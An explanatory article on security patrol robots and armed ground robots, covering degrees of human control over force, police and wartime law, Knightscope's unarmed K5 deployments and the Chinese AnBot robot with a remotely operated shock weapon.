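# Armed security robots: autonomous patrol, weapons and human control on the ground

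## What security robots do, and what arming them changes

A security robot is a mobile machine that watches over a place and reports what it detects. It may run on wheels, tracks or legs, and it usually carries cameras and a radio link to a control room, and often a loudspeaker. Shopping malls, factories, railway stations and police forces use these robots to patrol areas that guards would otherwise walk. Armies use the broader term unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) for any machine that operates on land with no one aboard, whether it hauls ammunition or fires a machine gun.

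Using robots as scouts is not a new idea. An American military project, the Mobile Detection Assessment and Response System, set out to produce robots that could guard sites indoors and outdoors. According to *The Application of a Dendritic Cell Algorithm to a Robotic Classifier* (2010), its robots stood still while they compared camera images to detect movement, then used other sensors to check whether the moving object was a person. Robots of this kind reported "interesting" events to a human operator, who dealt with them.

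Police forces, armies and manufacturers have fitted some robots with shock devices, nets, tear gas, explosives or guns. An unarmed robot that mistakes a cleaner for a burglar wastes a guard's time, but an armed one may injure the cleaner. How easily that can happen depends on which steps between detecting someone and using force the builders have left to software.

### One patrol, step by step

*SafeGuard ASF* (Canh, Viet and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that patrols unstaffed factories. The researchers work for Strike Robotics, the company behind the system, and tested it largely in simulation, so their figures are the company's own claims. The paper is still a useful example because it covers the whole chain of operation.

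A patrol robot first has to work out its own position. The robots in *Stochastic Surveillance Strategies for Spatial Quickest Detection* (2012) used a common method called Monte Carlo localisation. A laser rangefinder measures the distance to surrounding surfaces, and the software keeps many guesses about the robot's position and drops those that do not fit the measurements. Those robots updated their position estimates after every 2 centimetres of travel or 2 degrees of turn. Once a robot has a position and a map, it can plan how to follow a route. In the factory system, one program sets waypoints and another steers the robot between them, avoiding obstacles.

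The robot's camera feeds an object detector, a neural network that marks people in an image. A second network turns each person's appearance into a list of 512 numbers, which the software compares with stored lists for authorised staff. It treats the two lists as arrows in space and takes the cosine of the angle between them. A value of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and the threshold for a match is 0.7. Raising the threshold would let fewer strangers through but reject more authorised staff.

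The alarm rule applies when a person is in a restricted zone outside the permitted times and matches nobody on the staff list. The rule includes no test of whether the person is dangerous, so both a burglar and a lost electrician can trigger the alarm.

After an alarm, the robot approaches and issues a spoken challenge, other robots form a perimeter, and human guards decide whether to intervene. If the software rates a fire as fully developed, however, it sets off the extinguishing equipment immediately, without waiting for a person. The designers chose to give the software more freedom with fires, and another manufacturer could choose differently.

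In the company's tests, 97.1 per cent of intruder detections were correct, and the system caught 94.8 per cent of intruders. The first figure depends heavily on how common intruders are. If half the people in the test were intruders, the software wrongly flagged about 3 in every 100 harmless people. At a site where one person in a thousand is an intruder, the same error rate would make roughly 97 of every 100 alarms false. The results for complete scenarios are less reliable. Canh and colleagues report 88 per cent success and 2 per cent failure against intruders over 20 trials, but neither figure is possible because each trial is worth 5 percentage points.

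A slower patrol robot, described in *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), uses software that describes images in words. It got 114 of 125 trials right and took 2.5 to 25.2 seconds to produce an explanation or alert.

A person who checks the alarm will catch some of these errors and add others. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) describes a drone that plans its own route while an operator judges whether each scene contains anything abnormal. Because the operator can be wrong, the algorithm accumulates answers until it reaches the desired accuracy. Surveillance can often wait for a second answer, but once a weapon has fired, a second answer comes too late to prevent the shot.

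### What "autonomous" may refer to

Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, divide a weapon into four functions that engineers can automate separately: mobility, navigation, targeting and trigger. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, but it does not choose its target. In the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun, by their account, motion detectors handle the targeting, while movement and firing depend on people. A patrol robot with a rifle could drive along a fence autonomously but fire only when a distant guard triggers the weapon.

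Under remote control, a person at a distance steers the robot or fires its weapon over a communications link. The armed drones that the United States used widely after the attacks of September 2001 worked this way. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) points out that these drones did nothing without explicit instruction from an operator.

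A weapon has a human in the loop if it applies force only after a person approves that particular act. The Samsung gun, as Firlej and Taeihagh describe it, is an example. Every remotely fired weapon also meets this definition, but a weapon can meet it and still find and track its target without help.

When a human is on the loop, the machine acts unless a supervisor stops it in time. Defensive guns on ships, such as the American Phalanx, which fires at incoming missiles, can work this way when a crew member watches and can halt the fire.

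A machine uses force autonomously when it selects a target and applies force to it without a person approving that act. Reitinger, in *Warfare*, gives the example of a sentry gun that a commander switches on to engage any moving object within a set area. Strictly speaking, a weapon with a human on the loop also uses force autonomously, although a person supervises it.

The boundaries between these classes are not sharp. Reitinger classes the gun as out of the loop because, once active, it selects and engages targets by itself, although the commander can switch it off again, which arguably puts a human on the loop. *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call by Human Rights Watch for a ban on such weapons, likewise counts a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision is too limited to matter. An American delegation told experts in Geneva that even an operator who approves the machine's recommendations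 exercises little judgement, if any, when "only reflexively pressing a button". Everyday usage is looser still. DiNapoli (2026) observes in *The End of the Loop* that "human in the loop" generally conveys some degree of direct human involvement in a process. An official who promises a human in the loop may therefore mean a person who approves every shot, or much less.

So "autonomous armed robot" in a headline is ambiguous. It can mean a machine that drives itself and carries a weapon under a person's control, or one that picks out people and shoots them. Official terms do not resolve this. Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) explains that the Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" also covers weapons under human supervision, and diplomats still dispute the exact definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS). Film of a robot firing does not show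 who aimed the weapon, either. The Turkish news outlet Anews noted in November 2026 that public information does not always establish how much humans took part in individual attacks.

### Less-lethal weapons

In its human rights guidance for police, the United Nations (2019) defines less-lethal weapons as those that carry a lower risk of death or serious injury than firearms in expected or reasonably foreseeable use. These include batons, tear gas, electric-shock weapons and rubber bullets. The UN avoids the word "non-lethal" because any weapon can kill. For example, a plastic bullet can kill at close range, and tear gas can kill in an enclosed space, according to *The Use of Force in Law Enforcement Operations* (2022) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). A person may also survive a shot from a lethal weapon.

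A weapon's danger depends partly on who it is used on and where that person is. The UN wants police training to cover people who are especially vulnerable to a given weapon, and secondary injuries such as those from falling from a height after a shock. A detector that outputs only "person, not authorised" does not show whether someone is especially vulnerable or at risk of a secondary injury.

Under the UN definition, pointing a weapon at someone while threatening to fire is already a use of force. A robot that aims a shock weapon at a trespasser and plays a warning has therefore reached the last step of the chain, the use of force, before it fires.

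### Police rules and the law of war

Human rights law and domestic law govern policing. According to the ICRC's summary of the rules, officers may use force only if other means fail or have no prospect of working, and then only the least force that achieves a lawful aim. Where possible, they escalate in steps, from a spoken warning to a show of force, then less-lethal weapons, then lethal force. Firearms are a last resort against an imminent or grave threat of death or serious injury.

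This test concerns what a particular person is doing at a particular moment. The UN guidance describes an imminent threat as one that people can reasonably expect within a split second or, at most, several seconds. In the 2025 trial of the image-describing robot, 84 per cent of responses came within 14 seconds. By then, a threat that might have justified force has often passed or turned into an attack. The factory robot sends its alert in a little over a second, according to its maker, but a guard must still look at the scene and judge it.

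The United Nations also treats distance as a problem, because using force from afar reduces the chance to assess a situation and end it without violence. Under its guidance, people should keep "an appropriate measure of human control", and authorities should approve less-lethal weapons that work remotely, automatically or autonomously only if they can ensure lawful use. The guidance uses "should" for a preferred course and reserves "shall" for requirements.

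Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) goes further and argues that autonomous weapons could not meet the police test. The report says software would misread tone and context and could not talk a person down. It adds that someone facing an armed machine might not know how to behave, so the software would misread signs of fear as signs of a threat. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty on these weapons and concedes that human officers also commit abuses. Its claim that software is unlikely ever to interpret people as well as people do is a risky forecast. Its argument about frightened people is harder to answer, because better software would not obviously change how people react to an armed robot. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, says police must never use fully autonomous weapons that can apply lethal force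 against people at an assembly.

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs war. It allows a soldier to attack an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat, unless the fighter has surrendered or is out of action through wounds. Three rules protect civilians. Distinction requires the parties to tell military targets from civilians and to attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires a force to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking a target or calling off an attack.

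Police law also has principles of proportionality and precaution, but they differ from those in the law of war. A police officer must weigh the harm to the suspect as well as to bystanders, whereas the wartime proportionality rule does not count the enemy fighter's life. Precaution in policing means planning an operation to avoid force if possible, which is not what armies plan for. Using a robot that met the wartime standard could therefore still violate police law.

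The activity determines which of the two regimes applies. Soldiers who control a crowd or run a checkpoint may be doing police work, even during an armed conflict, and if so, police rules apply to them. A robot at a contested border can fall under either regime, depending on what its operators use it for.

Each institution turns these laws into working orders. Rules of engagement are a military's orders on when, against whom and how its forces may use force. The police equivalent is a use-of-force policy, set within the limits of domestic law and human rights law. Outsiders can see much less of the military version. Firlej and Taeihagh had to leave rules of engagement out of their analysis of American weapons policy because some are classified. The UN, by contrast, wants police to be open about their policies and criteria for using less-lethal weapons.

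### Four questions about an armed robot

An account of what a machine does alone has to cover movement, detection, target choice and firing separately, as well as how precisely people specified the target beforehand. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare a guided torpedo, whose crew chooses the target before launch, with a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain ship's sound and an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. Each has more room for interpretation than the one before, and they find no clear point at which the machine stops carrying out a human decision and starts making its own.

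The time and information available for a decision on force depend on who makes it. A commander who sets limits before a mission has time to think them through but has to guess at the circumstances. An operator who decides on the spot may have only seconds, but has more current information if the camera and the link deliver it.

If a purely remote-controlled weapon loses its link, nobody can fire it, which gives armies a motive to automate. Van Diggelen and colleagues list bad or jammed connections among the reasons for military autonomy, along with combat too fast for remote operators and robots too numerous for them to control. Losing the link is more dangerous for a weapon with a human on the loop, because the supervisor can no longer stop it. Unless the designers made it hold fire by default, it carries on unsupervised.

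*Responsibility for harm.* Under the UN guidance, all law enforcement officials, including commanders, are responsible for their own decisions, and states must regulate private security companies. These rules work well enough when an officer fires the weapon. For a machine that chose its own target, Human Rights Watch considered the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer and the robot itself, and found no satisfactory way to hold any of them legally responsible. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that the operator can end up being blamed for the system's design, even without having had the time or information to intervene.

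## Knightscope's unarmed patrol robots

The Californian company Knightscope rents out patrol robots that carry no weapons. William Santana Li, a former car executive, and Stacy Stephens, a former police officer, founded it in 2013. Its main outdoor model, the K5, has worked in car parks, shopping centres, hospitals and casinos, and for a few months in a New York subway station. The K5 is a good baseline for comparison with armed robots because it patrols and raises alarms by itself, but people decide what happens afterwards.

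Li calls arming robots a "bright red line" that he will not cross, according to Donaldson's *Knightscope K5 robot*, a trade-press profile that relies largely on the company's own account. He refuses because he thinks a robot that shocks or shoots people would destroy public trust. This is company policy, so later management could reverse it.

### How the K5 finds its way

The K5 is 1.64 metres tall, weighs 190 kilograms and moves at up to 4.8 kilometres an hour, about walking pace. It can climb ramps with gradients of up to 20 per cent but cannot use stairs.

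The K5 measures distances with six lidar units, which use laser light, and 13 sonar sensors, which use sound. Other sensors count wheel turns and measure acceleration and rotation. None of these is reliable alone. For example, a slipping wheel can make the robot overestimate how far it has moved. The software therefore uses simultaneous localisation and mapping. It estimates the robot's movement, compares the newest distance measurements with the map it has built, and uses the mismatch to correct both the estimated position and the map. The K5 also has a satellite receiver, but satellite positioning works poorly indoors and between tall buildings.

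Before a deployment, Knightscope's staff check that the site has a charging point and a good phone signal. Installation can take three to five days, and debugging can take another three to five. The client can then change the K5's patrol schedule through a web page or order it to park. The robot recharges without help.

Donaldson equates this with Level 5 autonomy, which on the scale for self-driving cars means driving anywhere and in any conditions that a human driver could manage. That label is too generous, because the K5 operates only on a mapped site with smooth surfaces and at temperatures between 0 and 46 degrees Celsius. It can work without a driver in large part because it moves slowly along a familiar route.

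### What happens after a detection

Four cameras near the top of the robot give it a 360-degree view. A thermal camera picks up fires, people in the dark and recently driven cars. The software detects people, reads number plates and registers nearby wireless devices.

An alert usually means that something has matched a rule. A person may be in a restricted area, a vehicle's plate may be on the client's list of unwelcome vehicles, or the thermal camera may have measured a dangerously high temperature. As in the factory system, none of these rules tests whether a person is dangerous.

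The robot sends the alert and live video over the mobile phone network to a control room that runs in a web browser. Police customers can have emergency dispatchers or assigned officers watch the feed. An apartment block owner who cannot keep someone at a screen all night can pay Knightscope's analysts to do it. Whoever is watching can speak through the robot's loudspeaker, type a message for it to read out, sound an alarm or call for help.

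Even when the robot works as designed, there may be nobody to respond. In October 2019, a woman in Huntington Park, California, pressed the alert button on a K5 to report a fight and reportedly heard only an instruction to step out of the way. The police chief said the button was not yet connected to his department.

### Two accidents

In July 2016 a K5 at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California, ran over the foot of a 16-month-old boy and bruised his leg. Knightscope apologised for what it called a "freakish accident". 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* recounts the company's claim that the robot veered to avoid the child, who ran backwards into it. The shopping centre took its K5s out of service while it investigated.

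Even if the company's version is right, it points to a weakness, because a robot must predict a person's movements to avoid them, and toddlers change direction without warning. The K5's walking pace also only partly offsets its weight. At full speed, it has roughly the kinetic energy of a 70-kilogram adult jogging at 8 kilometres an hour.

A year later, in July 2017, a K5 at a retail complex in Washington, D.C., drove into a fountain. Knightscope joked about it on Twitter, and Li said that the company was investigating and would supply a new robot for free. Company officials eventually blamed the navigation software, after the robot had slipped on loose bricks. The New York City Department of Investigation (2024), in *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report*, attributes the fall to the robot's failure to detect a set of stairs. Descending stairs are hard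 for obstacle sensors to detect because the floor drops away and there is no object in the robot's path. The department also notes that Knightscope was advertising the robots' ability to navigate safely around people and through complex environments when these accidents happened.

Knightscope now claims that its robots have operated autonomously for more than 4.4 million hours. If that is right, accidents serious enough to reach the press are rare. But minor bumps would seldom make the news, so press reports cannot establish an accident rate.

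### The Times Square trial

In April 2023 New York's mayor, Eric Adams, announced that the New York Police Department (NYPD) would try a K5 in the Times Square subway station. Fortune (2023) reported that the trial would last seven months, but when the robot started work on 22 September, Adams said two months. The robot was to patrol from midnight to 6 a.m., and the police planned to keep it to a set route along one passageway.

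The robot never patrolled alone. Adams had said a police officer would accompany it at all times, and Police1 reported that two officers did. He suggested that they were there to prevent vandalism and would not be needed after the trial. The city therefore never tested a robot patrolling without officers, which was the arrangement that was supposed to save money.

Adams called the K5 a good investment at $9 an hour. The trial cost $12,250, according to Audacy's *NYPD robot ends patrol of Times Square subway station*. The number of hours the robot patrolled is unclear. The trial officially ended in February 2024, but the mayor's office said the robot had been in storage since early December, according to Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot*. At six hours every night, it would have patrolled for about 420 hours by early December or about 800 by February.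 That puts the cost between $15 and $29 an hour, not counting the wages of the officers who walked beside it.

The Department of Investigation, which audits the NYPD's surveillance policies, asked for records of the trial's outcome. The police supplied only a deployment plan, dated two weeks after the patrols began. Without records of results, outsiders cannot tell whether the K5 prevented or detected any offences. The inspectors could not determine whether officers had followed the NYPD's published policy. They found that the policy falsely stated that the K5 had no known health or safety issues, although newspapers had reported the accidents in Palo Alto and Washington years earlier. The police told the inspectors that they had no plans to use the robot again.

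### Customers and losses in 2025 and 2026

A K5 began patrolling a parking garage in Dublin, a suburb of Columbus, Ohio, on 25 July 2025. The city ended the programme on 12 May 2026, saying that the robot did not fully meet its needs. Vugrincic (2026) reports in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* that the robot identified no criminal incidents in nearly ten months and did not help with any tickets or arrests. The city had paid $128,080 for two robots but never deployed the second. An expected refund would reduce the cost to $67,548.

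San Antonio's airport turned down a one-year, $21,000 lease on a Knightscope robot after testing it for a month. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the robot had struggled with badge scanning, communication and navigation, and that it did not respond efficiently to door alarms. Fox News also mentions problems with camera focus, live video and sound. 404 Media dates the test to 2024, but Futurism treated the airport's decision as recent news in 2026.

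The 404 Media article came from Proof News, a non-profit outlet that counted security robot programmes by all makers. It found at least 21 since 2015, of which at least 13 had ended. These counts can't be used as a failure rate for the industry, because a cancelled city contract is much easier to find than an unpublicised renewal at a warehouse. The Huntington Park police, for example, renewed their K5 contract for a sixth year. Knightscope claims 434 clients in 42 states, but it also sells emergency phones and human guard services, so probably fewer of them have a patrol robot.

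Knightscope has never made a profit. It lost $31.7 million in 2024 and $33.8 million in 2025, when its revenue was $11.3 million. Knightscope's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with the American financial regulator, lists accumulated losses of $237.3 million by the end of March 2026. The company also acknowledges in the filing that its auditor has substantial doubt that it can stay in business.

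In March 2026 Knightscope bought Event Risk, a company that supplies human guards. Second-quarter revenue rose to $9.0 million, more than three times that of a year earlier, and Knightscope (2026) attributes the increase to the acquisition. The net loss also grew, from $6.3 million to $14.1 million. Knightscope planned to deploy the first units of its new K7 robot in the fourth quarter of 2026.

### Do patrol robots reduce crime?

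Knightscope promises "crime reduction and/or elimination" in a brochure. It has also claimed that its systems helped officers stop carjackings, prevent vandalism and arrest a sexual predator, according to Police Magazine's *Knightscope's Robots Can Help Law Enforcement Officers Secure Facilities, Prevent Crime* (2018). Police in Huntington Park credited their robot with a fall in crime and a rise in arrests, and police in Las Vegas reported a significant drop in emergency calls from an apartment complex after a K5 arrived.

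These reports compare one place before and after a robot arrived, but don't compare it with a similar place that had no robot. A landlord is most likely to hire a robot after an unusually bad period, and crime often falls back after such a period anyway. Offenders may also have moved to a nearby street.

Dublin's ten months without an incident are ambiguous for a related reason. The robot may have deterred every incident, the garage may have been quiet anyway, or the robot may have missed everything that happened.

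In Salem, Oregon, three robots from another maker, Daxbot, patrolled a parking garage for three months in early 2026. Complaints about the garage were "drastically down" after the robots left. A police sergeant could not tell whether this was a lasting effect of the patrols or the result of new traffic-calming devices.

A convincing test would place robots at a random selection of similar sites, then count offences at all the sites, including those without robots, and in the surrounding streets. Some sites would have a cheaper visible deterrent instead. Li compares the K5's effect to that of a marked police car in a high-risk area, so the robot needs to deter more crime than a parked car to justify its rent. None of the results from Huntington Park, Las Vegas, Dublin or Salem comes from such a test. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told Proof News that visible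 cameras can deter crime in some cases, but he called the robots "security theater, more optics than results". The evidence from these customers is too weak to show whether he is right.

### Recordings and liability

Adams promised that the Times Square K5 would record no audio and use no face recognition. But under a provision of the police policy that the city's inspectors confirmed, the robot keeps video and acoustic data for 30 days. The inspectors also found that the first version of the policy contained a false statement that the K5 takes no biometric measurements, because it takes thermal readings. The police corrected this in December 2023.

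A promise about the robot's software also does not settle how its recordings will be used. *Under the Watchful, Unblinking Eye*, a JOLT Digest commentary, quotes the privacy campaigner Albert Fox Cahn as saying that no binding policy stopped the police from later running face recognition on the K5's images. It also argues that the police should have published a draft policy for comment before using the robot. The inspectors disagreed and accepted an addition to the existing camera policy, though they found it incomplete. After city law changed in 2025, the NYPD wrote a separate policy for its remotely controlled machines, *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026).

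Huntington Park agreed in 2018 to pay $240,000 for three years' use of a K5 that compared faces and number plates with police databases, according to *What the Watchbot Sees*. A false match could send an officer after the wrong person.

People who live on the street are exposed to a patrol robot for longer than passers-by are. An animal charity in San Francisco gave up its K5 in December 2017 after reports that it was using the robot to deter homeless encampments, which it denied. *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry* (Morris, 2017) reports that the charity had received hundreds of messages inciting violence and vandalism against its building.

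Liability for an injury is hard to assign because Knightscope and its client share control of the robot. Knightscope owns and maintains the K5s it rents out and updates their software every two weeks, while the client decides where and when they patrol. An injured person could plausibly claim against either, and the two might then argue over how to divide the cost. Nobody decided to run into the boy in Palo Alto, so a claim would depend on whether someone had been careless in designing the robot, maintaining it or choosing the site. The robot's video might show this, but the company and its client control it. The video is stored for 30 days, so it could be deleted before a lawyer asks for it.

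### The same faults with a weapon aboard

Carrying a weapon would make a robot's fall into a fountain little worse, unless the weapon went off. The same is true of a collision, where the robot's weight causes the harm.

False alerts would become much more serious if they could set off a weapon before anyone had looked at the screen.

Losing a connection would also matter more for an armed robot, especially one with a human on the loop. An unarmed K5 that loses its connection merely cannot send an alert until the network returns. Li told Donaldson that his engineers had expected constant coverage from phone networks, but that outages occurred even in large cities.

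People who vandalize an armed robot could also steal its weapon. New York thought its unarmed patrol robot needed protection from the public, and an armed one would need it more. A permanent police escort would offset much of the reduction in staff.

The missing records from Times Square would also be a more serious failing if the robot had been armed. Without them, the city learned little for its money from the unarmed trial. If a robot injured someone with a weapon, a court would need such records to decide whether the force was lawful.

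One weakness of unarmed robots is that people can ignore them. In Tempe, Arizona, a Daxbot ordered an onlooker to leave the premises, but he outwitted it on video and frequently went back to visit the robots. A maker could respond by giving its robots a means of force. Knightscope has added people instead, and now advertises "licensed armed and unarmed security agents" alongside its machines. A false alert from one of its unarmed robots could therefore still bring an armed guard.

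## AnBot, the Chinese patrol robot with a shock weapon

In April 2016 Chinese military researchers exhibited AnBot, a patrol robot with an electric shock weapon, at the Chongqing Hi-Tech Fair, a trade show in south-western China. The robot looked much like Knightscope's K5. Stacy Stephens of Knightscope said that, apart from the weapon, it was "basically a copy-and-paste job", according to *At Tech Fair, China Unveils Armed Robot*.

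Chinese reports said that a person fires AnBot's shock weapon by remote control, but several foreign reports based on them described a machine that decides for itself whom to shock.

### The prototype in Chongqing

AnBot stood 1.49 metres tall, measured 0.8 metres across and weighed 78 kilograms, less than half as much as a K5. Boing Boing's *Riot Control Robot Unveiled in China Looks Ominously Like a 'Doctor Who'* (2016) quotes these figures from an English report by People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper. The newspaper gave a patrol speed of 1 kilometre per hour, a top speed of 18 and an endurance of eight hours. At patrol speed, AnBot would cover about 8 kilometres before recharging, and any pedestrian could overtake it. At top speed, it could keep up with a good runner and, though lighter, would have nearly six times the kinetic energy of a K5 at full speed. It could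 not climb stairs.

People in trouble could press an SOS button on the robot's body or shout. According to TechNode (2016), AnBot recognised the word "help" and alerted a police officer.

It is less clear what else the robot could detect. The state news agency Xinhua, as carried by Business Standard in *China unveils 1st security robot* (2016), listed biochemical detection and bomb clearance as optional modules, so the robot at the fair may have had neither. The South China Morning Post's *Meet China's RoboCop* (2016) mentions sensors for explosives, drugs and weapons as if they were standard. International Business Times UK's *AnBot* adds that software searched the video for knives and guns. The developers said they had gone from concept to prototype in four months, which left little time to test whether the software could spot a knife in a crowd.

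People's Daily called the weapon an "electrically charged riot control tool". Foreign reporters compared it to a Taser, which shoots darts on wires, or a cattle prod, which has to touch its target. It was probably a contact weapon. A later Xinhua report, carried in Beijing Review's *First Security Robot in Service* (2016), calls it an "electric riot fork", and the journalist Chantal Yuen describes a demonstration in which AnBot grabbed a mannequin's leg. The shock itself is less well documented, and iHLS's *Watch China’s Autonomous Armed Security Robot* notes that a Chinese television report on the robot did not show it.

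### Who was said to fire it

People's Daily wrote that "the robot's control personnel can remotely deploy" the shock tool when people nearby face a threat. Xinhua also described a remote-controlled device.

Security Today's *China Unveils First Robot Security Guard* (2016) reported that the robot could "electrocute those who are not following the laws" and that the authorities could also operate it remotely if needed. Security Magazine's *China Unveils Weaponized Robot Security Guard* (2016) described an autonomous guard with weapons and did not mention an operator. domain-b's *China unveils robo cop that electrically zaps 'potential threats'* (2016) opened by describing a robot that shocks people "if it determines them to be a potential threat". The article later quoted the project's leader, Xiao Xiangjiang, as saying that AnBot patrols, avoids obstacles and recharges on its own but that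 its weapons work "by remote control".

The confusion may come from another sentence in People's Daily, which said AnBot could "patrol autonomously and protect against violence or unrest". A hurried reader could easily apply "autonomously" to both the patrolling and the protection. Popular Science's *China's New Security Dalek Is A Bad Idea* took the robot to be capable of fighting crime by itself and called the claim "dubious at best". The doubt was justified, but the developers had not claimed that the robot fired by itself. Nextgov's *Chinese Government Unveils 'Security Robot' to Squelch Riots* (2016) was more accurate, reporting that the weapon was not one of the autonomous functions.

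The evidence suggests that AnBot patrolled autonomously but that a human remotely controlled its weapon. Staff at the fair told reporters that a human pilot would be in charge whenever the weapon might have to fire, and the South China Morning Post also mentioned a remote human controller. In December 2016, when the robot was already working in an airport, *Meet the real-life robocop* (Ma, 2016) reported that officers could guide it remotely to disable or disarm a target. None of the reports of autonomous shocks cites a developer, a document or a demonstration.

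That conclusion rests on statements by the developers, the police and state media. Nobody outside the project reported examining the control system. iHLS wrote only that the weapon was remotely controlled "at this stage".

It is also unclear how much an operator who fires the weapon remotely judges the threat independently. According to International Business Times UK, the software alerts the control room when it detects something suspicious, and staff look at the live video and can then deploy the weapon. An operator alerted to a gun may be quicker to mistake a blurred umbrella for one. It is not known how much time and visual detail AnBot's operators had to correct such a mistake.

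### The developers and their critics

The university that developed AnBot is almost certainly the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha, Hunan province. The South China Morning Post and Xinhua both name it, and Xinhua identifies Xiao as director of its Institute of Electromechanical Engineering and Automation. The English People's Daily report named the National Defense University, a different military institution in Beijing, and many foreign outlets copied it. The report probably garbled the name. The university built the robot with a Hunan robotics company, and Xinhua later listed the Shenzhen police as a third developer.

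Xiao told PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, that AnBot had completed test runs at a military camp, an airport and a museum in Changsha with "very positive" feedback. He expected the first units to go to government and military sites, border points, airports, bus stations, banks, hotels and schools. An official of the China Security Association, a trade body run by the Ministry of Public Security, told the South China Morning Post anonymously that the market for police robots could exceed 10 billion yuan and that AnBot would "sell big" at less than 100,000 yuan. At 100,000 yuan each, a market of that size would be 100,000 robots. The official did not break down the estimate, and a trade body has reason to be optimistic about its own industry.

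The demand came after attacks such as the one at Kunming railway station in 2014, where attackers with knives killed at least 30 people, according to TechNode. Shi Zhongzhi, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who favours security robots, told the South China Morning Post that they could spare soldiers and guards terrible working conditions. But he expected them to carry out only certain duties in certain places, and said they would not work properly without human guidance.

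Frances Eve, a researcher at China Human Rights Defenders, objected to the people who would control the robots. She told the newspaper that the authorities could use them against ethnic, religious or political groups in the name of fighting terrorism or riots. She feared that political interference in Chinese policing could turn the robots into "an Orwellian surveillance tool". Her objection holds even if a person approves every shock. Most of it would also apply to an unarmed AnBot, since face recognition and a list of wanted people are enough for surveillance.

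The newspaper's second objection is that human officers might refuse an order that troubled them, whereas a robot would not. It cites a survey of more than 320 personnel who had helped to suppress the 2009 riots in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. The survey found trauma, depression and sleep disorders, which is evidence that such work harms officers but does little to show that they would disobey. AnBot's operator could still refuse to press the button, but remote control weakens this check because the operator is further from the victim and a commander needs only one willing person per robot.

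Other reactions were less serious. The Washington Times (2016) quotes a tweet by Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret American surveillance files: "Surely this will end well." Yuen found Chinese internet users asking whether the robot was another scam to get research funding and daring it to chase them down a staircase.

### From airport patrols to trade shows

Xinhua reported on 21 September 2016 that AnBot had entered service at Shenzhen airport, while Ma dates the start to August. The robot patrolled the departure hall of Terminal 3. Passenger Self Service says that it photographed travellers and sent the images to security staff for analysis, and that a human activates the shock weapon remotely. A Shenzhen police official told Xinhua that AnBot could deter suspects with sound and light or use its electric fork. In practice it seems to have served mostly as a mobile camera, and Business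 Standard's *Robots patrol Chinese airport* compared its role "for now" to that of a security camera.

AnBot has an eight-hour battery and must stop to recharge, so reports that it patrols round the clock are not strictly accurate. The airport patrols apparently continued into 2017, since WOSU's *New Robot Patrols Chinese Airport* (2017) describes them in the present tense.

A robot that patrolled Zhengzhou East railway station on 15 February 2017 may not have been an AnBot. Automation World identifies it as one, and the reported weight of 172 pounds matches the AnBot's, but the reported height of 50 inches is about 20 centimetres too short. Panorama.am's *Police robot makes China debut* (2017) calls the machine China's first police robot, which is odd if it was an AnBot, because that model had already been working in Shenzhen for months.

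The evidence from Shenzhen North railway station is firmer. In February 2018 police began using 20 robots of various kinds there for the Spring Festival rush, according to China Daily's *Robocops help patrol Shenzhen station* (2018). They included AnBot, supplied by Hunan Wanwei Intelligent Robot Technology. Five of the 20 had stun guns, but the article does not say which five. The supplier's marketing manager talked instead about the more than 300 railway questions his company had programmed AnBot to answer. Police said they were still testing the robots, and the reporter noticed that the robots sometimes got stuck or reacted slowly.

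By May 2019 AnBot was giving visitors information and directions and broadcasting prompts at an exhibition in Guiyang, according to China Daily's *Guiyang expo hires robot guardians* (2019), which calls it a "fourth generation" product. A newer model, the APV-S, patrolled outdoors and compared faces with police records. The article mentions no weapon on either robot.

The robots in Guiyang came from Guizhou Oneway Robot. Changsha Oneway Robotics now offers an Anbot-Y for housing estates and office parks and an APV-SD for police stations. The names "Wanwei" and "Oneway" sound alike and both firms have sold an AnBot, so they are probably the same business or closely related. The company's profile for Security Essen, a German trade fair, lists cameras, loudspeakers and face recognition but no shock device, so AnBot seems to have survived as a commercial product because its maker removed the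 weapon.

That undated profile is the last source found on AnBot. None of these reports records AnBot shocking a person, although an incident at a Chinese airport could have gone unreported. They also don't show when the airport patrols ended or whether the police there ever removed the weapon.

### Safeguards for a shock weapon on a moving robot

The accounts of AnBot describe one safeguard, the remote operator, though the developers may have built in others. The safeguards below come from an analysis of what any robot of this kind would need, not from AnBot's documented design, and the delays and limits are illustrative.

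An operator has to know whom the weapon will touch. If the video reaches the control room half a second late, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second has already moved 0.7 metres, and a bystander may be standing in front of the shock fork. When approving a shock, the operator should mark one person on the screen, and the robot should cancel the approval if it loses track of that person, if anyone else comes within reach or if a few seconds pass. A face match should never count as approval, because a wanted person is not necessarily an immediate threat. An SOS button makes the check harder because it draws a frightened person towards the weapon, possibly with an attacker close behind, and the operator must tell the two apart.

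A robot with a contact weapon must also get close to its target, and it can injure someone as it approaches. At 18 kilometres per hour, AnBot would travel 5 metres every second. With a half-second delay and moderate braking of 2 metres per second squared, it would need almost 9 metres to stop on an operator's command. It should therefore use its own distance sensors to slow down automatically near people. A separate switch should keep the weapon disabled until the robot has stopped and a sensor has confirmed that the target is in range.

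Someone whose leg is held in AnBot's clamp cannot back away or obey an order to leave, so a shock at that moment gives them no chance to comply.

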